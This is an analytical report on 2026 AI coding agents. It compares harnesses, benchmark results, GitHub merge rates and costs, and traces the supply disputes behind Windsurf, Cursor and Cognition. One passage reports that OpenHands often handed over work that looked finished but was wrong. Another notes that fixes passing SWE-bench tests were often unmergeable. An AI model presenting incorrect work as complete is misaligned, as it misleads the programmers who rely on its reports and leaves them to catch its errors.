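Managing the model's context matters much more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two versions of one harness with a window of 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of what OpenAI gave codex-1. The first version kept the whole conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43 for the first, and the same changes helped three other models.

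The effect seems smaller with larger context windows. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten the conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of space on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. But the other two harnesses, which do shorten it, also failed most of those tasks. An agent that works for many hours can fill even a large window, so managing memory well may still give a harness an advantage on jobs much longer than these.

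Training can also tie a model to one harness. Models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, according to research that Liu and Han cite. This could matter a lot for Composer, which Anysphere trained in an imitation of Cursor. The effect does not seem to be general, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three, so DeepSeek's harness gave it no visible advantage.

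### Why other studies report large gaps

Some published differences are much larger. On one benchmark that Liu and Han cite, the best and worst of six harnesses using the same pool of models scored 23.8 points apart. On another, the gap among five harnesses using a single model was 27.4 points. Almost all such figures come from one run of each combination of harness and model, but reruns usually differ by only a few points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this big.

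Differences in how well the harnesses were connected to the benchmark better explain at least the second figure. Each harness needs an adapter, software that gives it the task in a usable form and collects its answer for scoring. In the study with the 27.4-point gap, the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If the adapters for the five harnesses were not equally good, part of the gap comes from differences in the researchers' integration work.

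The best evidence in favor of a startup's harness comes from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where many companies submitted agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Gorinova and colleagues list nine of these entries, and Claude Code came last among them with 58.0%. Droid, from the startup Factory, scored 69.9%, and ForgeCode came first with 79.8%. The margins of error are three points or less, so the gaps are real differences in performance on this benchmark. Several smaller companies appear to have gotten much better results from Anthropic's model than Anthropic did.

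But the entries may not have used the model the same way. Gorinova and colleagues point out that the effort setting can change the results even when the model's name stays the same. A company can also keep adjusting its harness until it does well on these tasks, and Anthropic may have had less reason to do so than a startup that needed attention. To settle the question, someone would have to run ForgeCode, Droid and Claude Code on new command-line tasks with the same settings and time limits.

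*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a similar test of two models in three other harnesses, OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose. The models had up to 15 minutes for each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same kind. One model scored between 48% and 50% across the three harnesses, and the other between 38% and 46%. Each combination ran once, and one task is worth two percentage points, so even the eight-point gap could be chance.

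These gaps are much smaller than those on the leaderboard, but the experiment may have made the harnesses too similar. Vats and Golev gave all three nearly the same system prompt, including the same advice on how to debug and test. Companies put a lot of work into their prompts, and this experiment could not measure whether that work helps.

### Tokens and money

Harnesses differ more clearly in cost. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. Figures after a comma are from reruns.

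| Model and currency | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.86, 2.42 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. With Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost nearly the same.

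Part of the reason is the text that a harness sends with every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions came to 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's to 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's to 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, despite the short prompt. It took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step resends the growing conversation. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness affected some models' token use more than others'. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

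The largest reported difference is harder to believe. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But by their figures, Goose used only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a full prompt. Goose may have counted its tokens differently, and they acknowledge that possibility in general terms.

Arjmandi found such a mistake in his own work. Some toolkits' input token counts include text that the provider has stored from an earlier step, while others list that text separately. His software treated all the counts alike, which made deepagents look five to eight times as expensive as it was. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's toolkit and about 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The corrected figure for Anthropic's toolkit is still uncertain because 58 runs left no usage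 record.

### Devin, Cursor and everyday work

None of these controlled tests included Devin, Cursor or Windsurf. Their results make it less likely that any of the three had a much better harness for well-defined bug fixes in 2026, but they don't rule it out. The Coding Agent Index includes Cursor's harness, but its best GPT-5.5 entry in Codex used a higher effort setting than the one in Cursor. A direct test is possible because Cursor's users can choose a lab's model and Cognition offers GPT-6 Astra in Devin's terminal version.

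The tests also leave out some of the work that the startups say they put into their products. Each agent gets a machine with the project already installed, so the tests don't measure how well an agent handles that setup. Cognition put a lot of work into preparing such machines for Devin, and an agent that handles this well could finish tasks that another cannot even start.

Two agents with the same score can also require different amounts of attention from the user. In Vats and Golev's experiment, Goose usually stopped when stuck. OpenHands more often handed over work that looked finished but was wrong, so a programmer would have to catch the mistake. OpenCode was more likely to run out of time, and about twice per task it took a turn without changing a file or running a new command. None of the experiments measured how long a person needed to check the results or whether they could step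 in early, as Cursor's users can.

Benchmarks also omit teamwork. They test only the harness around a single agent, using issues that somebody has already described clearly. Gorinova and colleagues distinguish that harness from the larger system that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them and responds to reviewers. Devin's Slack integration and its ability to answer review comments belong mostly to this larger system. A company could test it by giving two products the same model and a month of ordinary tickets, then counting the changes its maintainers accept and the hours they spend on reviews.

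## How often maintainers merge each agent's work

Benchmarks show whether an agent's fix passes a set of tests. On GitHub, a project's maintainers also decide whether they want the change, and anyone can look up their decisions. Since 2025, researchers have used these public records to compare Devin, Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

### How researchers find an agent's pull requests

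Most of these studies use AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They found each agent's pull requests by searching GitHub for the traces it leaves. Devin opens pull requests from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor use branch names that start with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". Claude Code names Claude as a co-author in the pull request description.

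This method misses a lot of work. Users can turn off the line crediting Claude Code, and edits by Cursor's local agent appear under the programmer's own name. So "Cursor" in these studies mainly means its cloud agent.

By 22 June 2025 the AIDev dataset had 456,535 pull requests, and 411,621 of them came from Codex, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. A later version has 932,791, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. AIDev does not cover Jules.

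GitHub's Copilot coding agent, announced in May 2025, is a cloud agent separate from the Copilot that completes lines of code. A user typically assigns it an issue, and it opens a draft pull request without asking first. The user then requests changes by reviewing the draft. Codex opens a pull request only after the user has approved the work, so Copilot's failures are more likely to appear in the public record.

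### Pull requests that somebody reviewed

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev's popular, permissively licensed projects. It includes only pull requests with at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. The last column covers only 19 May to 30 July 2025, when all five agents were active.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate | Merge rate, common period |
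|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

The data include only 139 pull requests from Claude Code, so its true merge rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 79%, and its rank is unreliable. Cursor ranked second, which shows that a startup's agent could get its work merged about as often as the labs' agents did.

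The requirement for a review or comment affected Codex most. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests in the popular projects received no review comments. Pinna and colleagues' conditions together removed 91% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 53% of Devin's. Codex still came first among the remaining pull requests, so its lead can't be due only to people merging its work without comment.

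The clearest gap was in bug fixes. Maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's fixes, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. The abstract of Pinna and colleagues' paper describes Cursor as the agent that excels at fixes, but Codex's rate is higher. They made 64 comparisons, each between two agents on one type of task. Six were significant after correction for the number of tests, and Devin had the lower merge rate in four of them. This matches Answer.AI's experience in late 2024, when Devin failed to complete any of the team's tasks on existing code.

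The type of task also affects an agent's overall merge rate. Across all five agents, maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. More than half of Claude Code's pull requests added features, while 41.6% of Copilot's were bug fixes. An agent could rank higher just because its users asked for more documentation.

Another problem is that Pinna and colleagues treated every pull request as independent, although many came from the same project. In an early version of AIDev limited to projects with at least 500 stars, Devin's 2,729 pull requests came from 130 projects, an average of 21 per project, compared with six for Codex. A few projects that used Devin heavily and rejected most of its work could therefore have lowered its merge rate considerably.

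### Devin's rising merge rate

Devin was the only agent whose merge rate rose consistently, by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. Its lower merge rate in the early months accounts for much of its last place in the full sample. In the common period, it tied with Copilot.

Pinna and colleagues say Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% and levelled off near 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the 68.0% for the last 11 weeks of the data. The trend line seems to give each week equal weight, so Devin may have done worse in its busiest weeks. The weekly rates also varied a lot, and a straight line explains only about a third of that variation.

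They also argue that the trend may understate Devin's progress, because features grew by 9.8 points as a share of its work and are harder to get merged than documentation. But Rahman and colleagues found that projects merged 54% of Devin's features and 43% of its fixes. If features replaced fixes, the change would have raised Devin's overall merge rate by only about one point.

The data can't show why Devin improved. Cognition released Devin 2.0 and cut its price sharply in April 2025, in the middle of the period, so both the product and its users changed. GitHub also records the agent but not the model behind it, so the merge rates for Devin and Cursor don't show how much is due to the startup and how much to the lab that built the model.

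### Why the rankings disagree

Other researchers rank the agents differently, partly because they count pull requests differently. The first column below shows merged pull requests as a share of all those submitted to the popular projects, including any still open, using counts from Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). The other two columns come from Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh's *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which covers 9,428 closed pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025.

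| Agent | All submitted, popular projects | Closed, Python projects | Closed, Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

Copilot is last in the first column, probably in part because many of its drafts stay open. It is third in the second column, which excludes open pull requests.

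The adjusted figures account for differences in how readily projects accept agents' work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates a separate baseline for each project, then compares the agents as if they all worked in an average project. Codex's merge rate drops from 90.0% to 73.5%, which suggests that much of its work went to projects that merge nearly everything. Claude Code's rises from 75.8% to 84.3%.

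After this adjustment, Claude Code was significantly ahead of Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Its lead over Codex was not significant, and Claude Code had only 219 pull requests in the sample. Devin was still last by a wide margin, which answers part of the objection about its few, heavily used projects. But the model doesn't adjust for task type, so Devin's users could still have given it harder work than other agents got in the same projects.

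Humans had a merge rate of about 85% in the Python projects, roughly the same as Claude Code's adjusted rate.

Newer samples may include too few of Devin's pull requests to rank it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 18,375 merged, agent-supported pull requests in Java projects. Claude Code contributed to 5,387 of them, Cursor to 292 and Devin to nine.

### Jules

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) studied 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, including some by Jules. Claude Code and Codex had higher merge rates than humans, while Copilot and Devin had lower ones. Jules's rate was lower in the projects with the most stars.

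Only 1.4% of Jules's pull requests went to projects with at least 100 stars, and 75.7% went to projects with none. AIDev's popular subset would therefore have contained very little of Jules's work even if AIDev had covered Jules. In a project without stars, the person who merges a change is probably often the one who asked for it.

Two trackers report very different merge rates for Jules. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, which has followed pull requests since May 2025, reports a rate of 92.96%, just behind Codex at 93.38% and far ahead of Devin at 74.09%. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 43.3% for Jules in mid-2026, the lowest of seven agents.

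LogicStar counts only closed pull requests. If Amplifying also counts open ones, and users left many of Jules's pull requests open, that would explain some of the gap. The two figures also cover different periods. LogicStar's is based on 237,311 pull requests by Jules, about as many as Amplifying counted in May 2026 alone. The gap is hard to explain further because Amplifying does not publish its exact search queries, according to its *Methodology*.

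In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the weekly pull request counts for Jules and the Copilot agent both fell by about 99% or more in four weeks. By late November 2026, they were down to nine for Jules and 170 for the Copilot agent. Two unrelated products are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month, so the agents may have changed how they label their work, though Google may have wound Jules down.

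### Merging without a second person

A merge is better evidence of quality if someone other than the agent's user looked at the code. Amplifying checked whether that had happened for 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars.

| Agent | Merge rate, mid-2026 | Merged work with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% |
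| Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% |

The two agents with the highest merge rates had some of the lowest review rates. Many of their users were probably merging code into their own projects. They may have read the code carefully first, in the terminal or in ChatGPT, but GitHub has no record of that. Popescu and colleagues found that the median merged Codex pull request in 2025 had been open for half a minute.

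Cursor's 66.4% may therefore be a better result than it looks, because a second person reviewed most of its merged work. Review can't explain Devin's low merge rate in the same way, since its review rate was also low. The review figures are also not quite comparable, because Amplifying counts any human reviewer other than the author, and Devin's pull requests come from its own account. A user who approves work she assigned to Devin counts as a second person, but a user who reviews Claude Code's work in a pull request under her own name does not.

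Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or a build or test failed. Of these reasons, only a failed build or test is clearly the agent's fault.

Larger changes are also harder to merge. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 60.6% of Devin's pull requests without tests and 44.1% of those with them. But the ones with tests changed a median of 335 lines, compared with 78 for the others. Maintainers may have objected to their size, or users may have given Devin harder tasks in those cases.

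### After the merge

Maintainers sometimes revert code after merging it. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted one as reverted if a later commit touched its most-changed file and had a message indicating a reversal. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

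This makes it less likely that Devin's low merge rate came only from stricter reviewers. Stricter reviewers should have merged mainly Devin's better work, and projects should have reverted less of it. However, the comparison isn't controlled, and searching commit messages misses cases where someone rewrote the code without saying so.

Researchers disagree about whether agents' code causes more trouble than human code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Programmers changed agents' lines about as often as human ones overall, but they made corrections, such as bug fixes and reversals, at a 46% higher rate in agents' lines. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more work without review.

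However, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by humans, and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. Their sample covered only Python and ended six months earlier. They also counted whole pull requests rather than lines, so a large faulty change had the same weight as a small one.

### Fixes that pass the tests but would not be merged

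The field studies cannot give every agent the same task. SWE-bench can, but its tests don't measure whether anyone would want the code. METR had maintainers review fixes that had passed those tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the same problem with o3.

SWE-bench scores therefore overstate how much usable work an agent produces. An agent that passes slightly fewer tests than another could still have more of its work merged if it follows a project's style more closely. Maintainers also reject some of what people submit, so agents' work should be compared with human work judged in the same way.

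Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark gives every model the same tasks, as SWE-bench does, but its score is meant to reflect whether a maintainer would merge the result. Artificial Analysis describes its own version of the test the same way. This design removes the effects of users choosing which tasks to hand over and of projects merging everything.

But FrontierCode scores each new attempt by criteria written in advance, not by a real decision from the project's maintainers. Cognition also sells Devin, which has some of the lowest merge rates in the field studies, so it has an interest in how people define mergeable code. A good check would be to have outside maintainers review the same models' work without knowing which model wrote it, and see whether they prefer the models that score higher on FrontierCode.

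## Dependence on lab models, revenue and acquisitions

Models from labs that sold competing agents probably wrote many of the pull requests from Cursor and Devin. Such a lab can withhold its newest model from a startup or stop supplying the startup with models altogether. Anthropic did this to Windsurf in 2025, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would do the same to Cursor. In both cases, the trigger was a sale of the startup to a rival of the lab.

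### Windsurf in 2025

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Although the deal had not closed, Anthropic already treated Windsurf as part of a competitor and did not give it direct access to the Claude 4 models released that month. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers.

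Windsurf's editor, agent loop and code search still worked after Anthropic restricted the company's direct access to Claude. Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, and users could enter their own Anthropic key and pay Anthropic directly. The restriction therefore made Windsurf less convenient and more expensive for people who wanted Claude.

OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google then paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Three days later Cognition announced it would buy the rest of Windsurf, including the editor, brand, customers and most of the employees. Cognition put Windsurf's run rate at $82 million and said its users would again have full access to the latest Claude models.

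Windsurf's product had hardly changed in the few weeks before Anthropic changed its mind, so Anthropic's objection was to OpenAI as an owner. Anthropic was willing to supply Cognition, although Devin and Windsurf both competed with Claude Code.

Google already had its own frontier model and an enormous number of users when it paid for Windsurf's engineers and the right to use their technology. It did not take over the product or its customers, and it later released Antigravity. So what Google valued most in Windsurf was its staff's knowledge of how to build a coding agent. That is some evidence that harness work was valuable, though companies also pay a great deal for AI researchers who have never built a harness.

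### SpaceX buys Cursor

In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. If SpaceX decided against the purchase, it would pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Quartz (2026). The data company PitchBook (2026) describes this work as model training. SpaceX had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI two months earlier, so it already had data centres and a family of models, Grok.

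SpaceX lacked a strong position in coding. Tech Brew (2026) noted that few people considered Grok competitive with the top labs' models at programming, and that Cursor had a large base of developers, which xAI could not easily build itself and whose feedback and usage could improve Grok. When a programmer rejects an edit or asks the agent to try again, the company gets an example of what went wrong. Anysphere had already used such signals to train its completion model. If SpaceX chose to pay only the $10 billion, it could keep any improvements to Grok from the partnership.

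Anysphere had its own reasons to want a partner with computing power. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* says that Anysphere declared a state of emergency and prioritized training its own model because of competition from Claude Code, especially after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

SpaceX agreed to the full purchase in June and completed it on 14 August. It paid entirely in shares, and the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing. The $60 billion price therefore partly reflects how highly investors valued SpaceX. PitchBook, which was sceptical of the April agreement, calculated that the rumoured $2 trillion valuation for SpaceX's stock market listing was 125 times its 2025 revenue. At that valuation, SpaceX would be paying for Cursor with shares worth about 3% of the company, which is easier to justify than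 paying $60 billion in cash.

PitchBook also saw the agreement as part of a worrying pattern of xAI absorbing money without a clear path to catching up with the leading labs. On this view, the price reflects how badly SpaceX needed a coding product, and SpaceX might have paid much less if Grok had been doing well.

### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for and left its existing models in Cursor until the cutoff, but said it would provide no new ones. It released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, a few days later.

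OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports that the admission concerned xAI's use of OpenAI's model outputs.

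This worry makes sense especially for a coding agent. When a Cursor user runs an OpenAI model, Cursor handles the output and often the user's reaction to it. A company that trains its own models could use those records to make a competing model imitate OpenAI's. The usage data that attracted SpaceX to Cursor could therefore make Cursor a risky customer for OpenAI. But OpenAI's notice does not mention that OpenAI also sells Codex and would have gained if programmers had left Cursor to get its newest models.

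Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become an executive at SpaceX, said that OpenAI models made up only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. If so, most users would hardly have noticed the loss. But Truell had an incentive to play down the problem, and Hart's article doesn't explain whether he was counting requests, tokens or spending, which could give very different percentages. If the count included Cursor's completion model, which runs constantly as people type, the labs' share of the difficult agent work would be higher than their share of all traffic. The figure also doesn't show how many users would have wanted Astra.

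Cursor may still depend on the labs despite OpenAI's small share, since much of the other 95% may have gone to Claude. Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, report that within hours Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for Claude models in Cursor. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut Windsurf's supply because OpenAI was about to buy it. This time Anthropic was a commercial partner of Cursor's owner, SpaceX, and had a chance to take business from OpenAI, so competition between suppliers protected Cursor, at least in this case.

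On 12 November OpenAI extended access instead of ending it, and set no new deadline. On 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, OpenAI announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now has the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections on how others can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams had made this possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

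The protections fit OpenAI's original explanation, but OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they solve the problem. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports other possible motives suggested by TechCrunch, all unconfirmed. OpenAI may not have wanted to give up a popular coding tool while trying to increase its revenue before a stock market listing. SpaceX, which had just paid $60 billion for that tool, may also have hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

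OpenAI's models never disappeared from Cursor, but the dispute still hurt the product. Cognition was offering Astra in Devin in September, while Cursor's users apparently had to wait until December or pay OpenAI through their own API keys. Cursor advertises a choice of the best models, so three months without one of them was a disadvantage, and it was unrelated to the quality of Anysphere's agent.

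### Cognition stays independent

Cognition has used its independence as a selling point. *More Devins in More Places* (27 May 2026) announced that the company had raised more than $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, and called it "the independent agent lab". Cognition said it worked closely with all the foundation model labs and so could give customers the best of each. It tests models on more than 100 categories of software work, then designs Devin to use a suitable one and control spending.

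If a cheap model can update a dependency as well as an expensive one, Devin can save a customer money by using the cheap model for that task and the expensive one for a difficult bug. A lab could do the same with its own large and small models, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, but it has little reason to send work to a competitor's model. Cognition can also switch to another lab's models when they become the best available or when a supplier withdraws.

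Cognition's own model, SWE-1.6, was part of this strategy. Cognition said it had become the most used model in Windsurf and that customers loved its speed and cost. Its popularity doesn't show that it was as capable as the labs' models, since people may often use a fast, cheap model for small edits. SWE-1.6 was far behind GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode, so it probably helped Cognition mainly by lowering the cost of routine work.

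Independence also protects Cognition's access to the labs' models, as Windsurf's and Cursor's experiences show. Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor after launching Claude Code, and OpenAI supplied Cursor for more than a year after launching the Codex cloud agent. Both labs seem to tolerate customers that compete with their agents, but they became much less tolerant when a customer was about to join, or had joined, a rival that trains frontier models. If a lab bought Cognition, other labs could likewise become less willing to supply it.

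The labs could still stop supplying Cognition, which now trains its own coding models. Its supplier contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know how much notice it would get. Having several suppliers helps if one of them leaves, but it would help much less if Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their prices, because SWE-2.1 and the best open-weight models still trailed their models on many tests.

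In the same post, Cognition says that Devin commits 89% of the code from the company's own engineers, with local agents in Windsurf committing the rest, and that enterprise usage had grown more than tenfold since the start of 2026. It also says that Mercedes-Benz cut a modernization project from eight months to eight days, but it doesn't describe the project or say who made the eight-month estimate, so this result can't be compared with the field studies. The 89% figure shows that Cognition's engineers rely heavily on Devin, but they also know its weaknesses better than any customer could.

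### Run rates compared

None of these companies has published audited revenue for its coding agent. The available figures are run rates, which annualize revenue from a recent period, often a single month. The $4 billion figure for Cursor in June 2026 comes from Parameter, a financial news site that does not name its source. Sacra also gives $4 billion but dates it to 2025, apparently by mistake, since it puts Cursor's run rate at the end of that year at $1.2 billion.

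| Date | Product | Run rate | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Windsurf | $82 million | Cognition |
| November 2025 | Cursor | Over $1 billion | Anysphere |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | Anthropic |
| End of 2025 | Cursor | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| January 2026 | Codex | $1 billion | Sacra |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion | Sacra |
| May 2026 | Cognition, including Windsurf | $492 million | Cognition |
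| June 2026 | Cursor | $4 billion | Parameter |

Cursor and Claude Code had about the same revenue run rate in November 2025, although Claude Code had been on general sale for only six months. By February 2026, Claude Code's run rate was about twice what Cursor's had been at the end of 2025. If the $4 billion figure is right, Cursor then more than tripled its revenue in half a year, so Claude Code did not succeed by taking most of Cursor's customers. The market was growing fast enough for both. Cognition was much smaller, with about an eighth of Cursor's run rate in mid-2026.

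Investors nevertheless paid more for each dollar of Cognition's revenue. Its $26 billion valuation was 53 times its run rate, while SpaceX paid 15 times Cursor's, again assuming the $4 billion figure is right. Investors may have expected Cognition to grow faster. But they bought only about 4% of the company, and a few optimistic investors can set the price of a stake that small.

Cursor's revenue became harder to track after the sale. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI segment earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second. According to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, the company attributed the segment's growth over the past year to new cloud agreements, Cursor and wider use of Grok, but gave no separate figure for Cursor.

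SpaceX owned Cursor for about seven weeks of that quarter. At a run rate of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have brought in roughly $500 million in that time, or a tenth of the segment's $5 billion increase since the second quarter. Renting out computing power probably contributed far more. Anthropic alone reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for it, or $15 billion a year, almost four times Cursor's run rate.

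### Buying from a rival with a flat-rate plan

A startup that resells a lab's model has to pay the lab's token prices, a cost the lab itself does not have. Suppose a programmer gives an agent five substantial tasks a day for 20 working days. In the May 2026 Coding Agent Index, a task in Codex with GPT-5.5 at its highest effort cost $4.82 at OpenAI's token prices, so her 100 tasks would cost $482. A startup paying those prices would lose money if it charged her less than $482.

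OpenAI can include Codex in a flat-rate ChatGPT plan, such as the $200 Pro plan that first offered it, because it pays only the cost of running the model, not the token prices it charges others. If running the programmer's 100 tasks cost OpenAI $150 (an invented figure, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real one), it would make $50 on her $200 subscription. The same tasks would cost the startup $282. Flat-rate plans have usage limits, so she might not get all 100 tasks. Large customers like Cursor may negotiate discounts, but a discount would have to be very large to close this gap.

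The lab can also afford to lose money on some heavy users, because many others pay the same price and use little. Startups with subscriptions can do that too, but if the heaviest users choose the flat-rate plan with the most generous limits, the company offering it gets the most expensive customers. When Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of requests with one based on token prices in June 2025, many users complained about unexpected charges, and the company apologized and offered refunds.

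Tunguz, a venture investor, likewise wrote in April 2026 that buying from suppliers with competing products put pressure on Cursor's margins. He gave no margin figures, and Anysphere hasn't published any, so it's unclear how severe the pressure was. That pressure explains why both startups trained their own models even when the labs' models were better. In the same index, the standard version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task, so the programmer's 100 tasks would cost $7. SpaceX's data centres could further lower the cost of running such a model.

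### What the buyers were paying for

These deals can be read as evidence that the packaging around a model was worth billions. SpaceX already had frontier models, data centres and its own terminal agent, but still paid $60 billion for Cursor. According to Engadget, SpaceX's terminal tool has kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's harness, the software that coordinates agents. SpaceX evidently decided that this harness was better than its own. The switch is stronger evidence than the purchase price, because SpaceX could have bought Cursor for its customers and discarded the software.

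It does not show that Cursor's harness was better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. xAI was behind in coding, so its terminal agent may have been easy to beat. SpaceX might also have preferred Cursor's software because it already worked with many companies' models, which would be useful even if its agents succeeded no more often. The controlled tests of 2026 found little difference in success rates between good harnesses, so this compatibility may well be the better explanation.

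The deals can also be read as proof that model makers held the advantage. Anysphere had one of the most popular coding products in the world and still felt it had to train its own models. Tunguz described the $10 billion arrangement as a way for Cursor to gain independence it did not yet have, but the startup then became part of a company that trains models and could supply the computing power. Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude over a purchase that never happened.

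SpaceX's own position doesn't fit this reading well. It already had what the startups supposedly needed, but Grok and all that computing power had not produced a coding agent that programmers wanted to use. Strong models seem to have been necessary for a leading product, but xAI's were not strong enough at coding, and its data centres did not quickly make up for this. Cursor's usage data may have been worth a lot because it could improve the models, in which case the product and the model can't be valued separately.

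The two readings are compatible because they concern different advantages. Cursor had customers that SpaceX could not easily win by itself, but it relied on the labs for models it could not easily replace. The size of the payment reflects how scarce such customers and models were to a particular buyer in 2026. Google, which had many users and a strong model, hired Windsurf's engineers and left its customers to Cognition.

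### Revenue as evidence of capability

Revenue shows that customers found a product worth its price. It also suggests that Devin became more reliable than it was for Answer.AI in late 2024, since companies rarely keep increasing their spending on an agent that fails most of its tasks. Renewals would be better evidence, because a customer who renews has already seen the results, but Cognition has not published its renewal rate.

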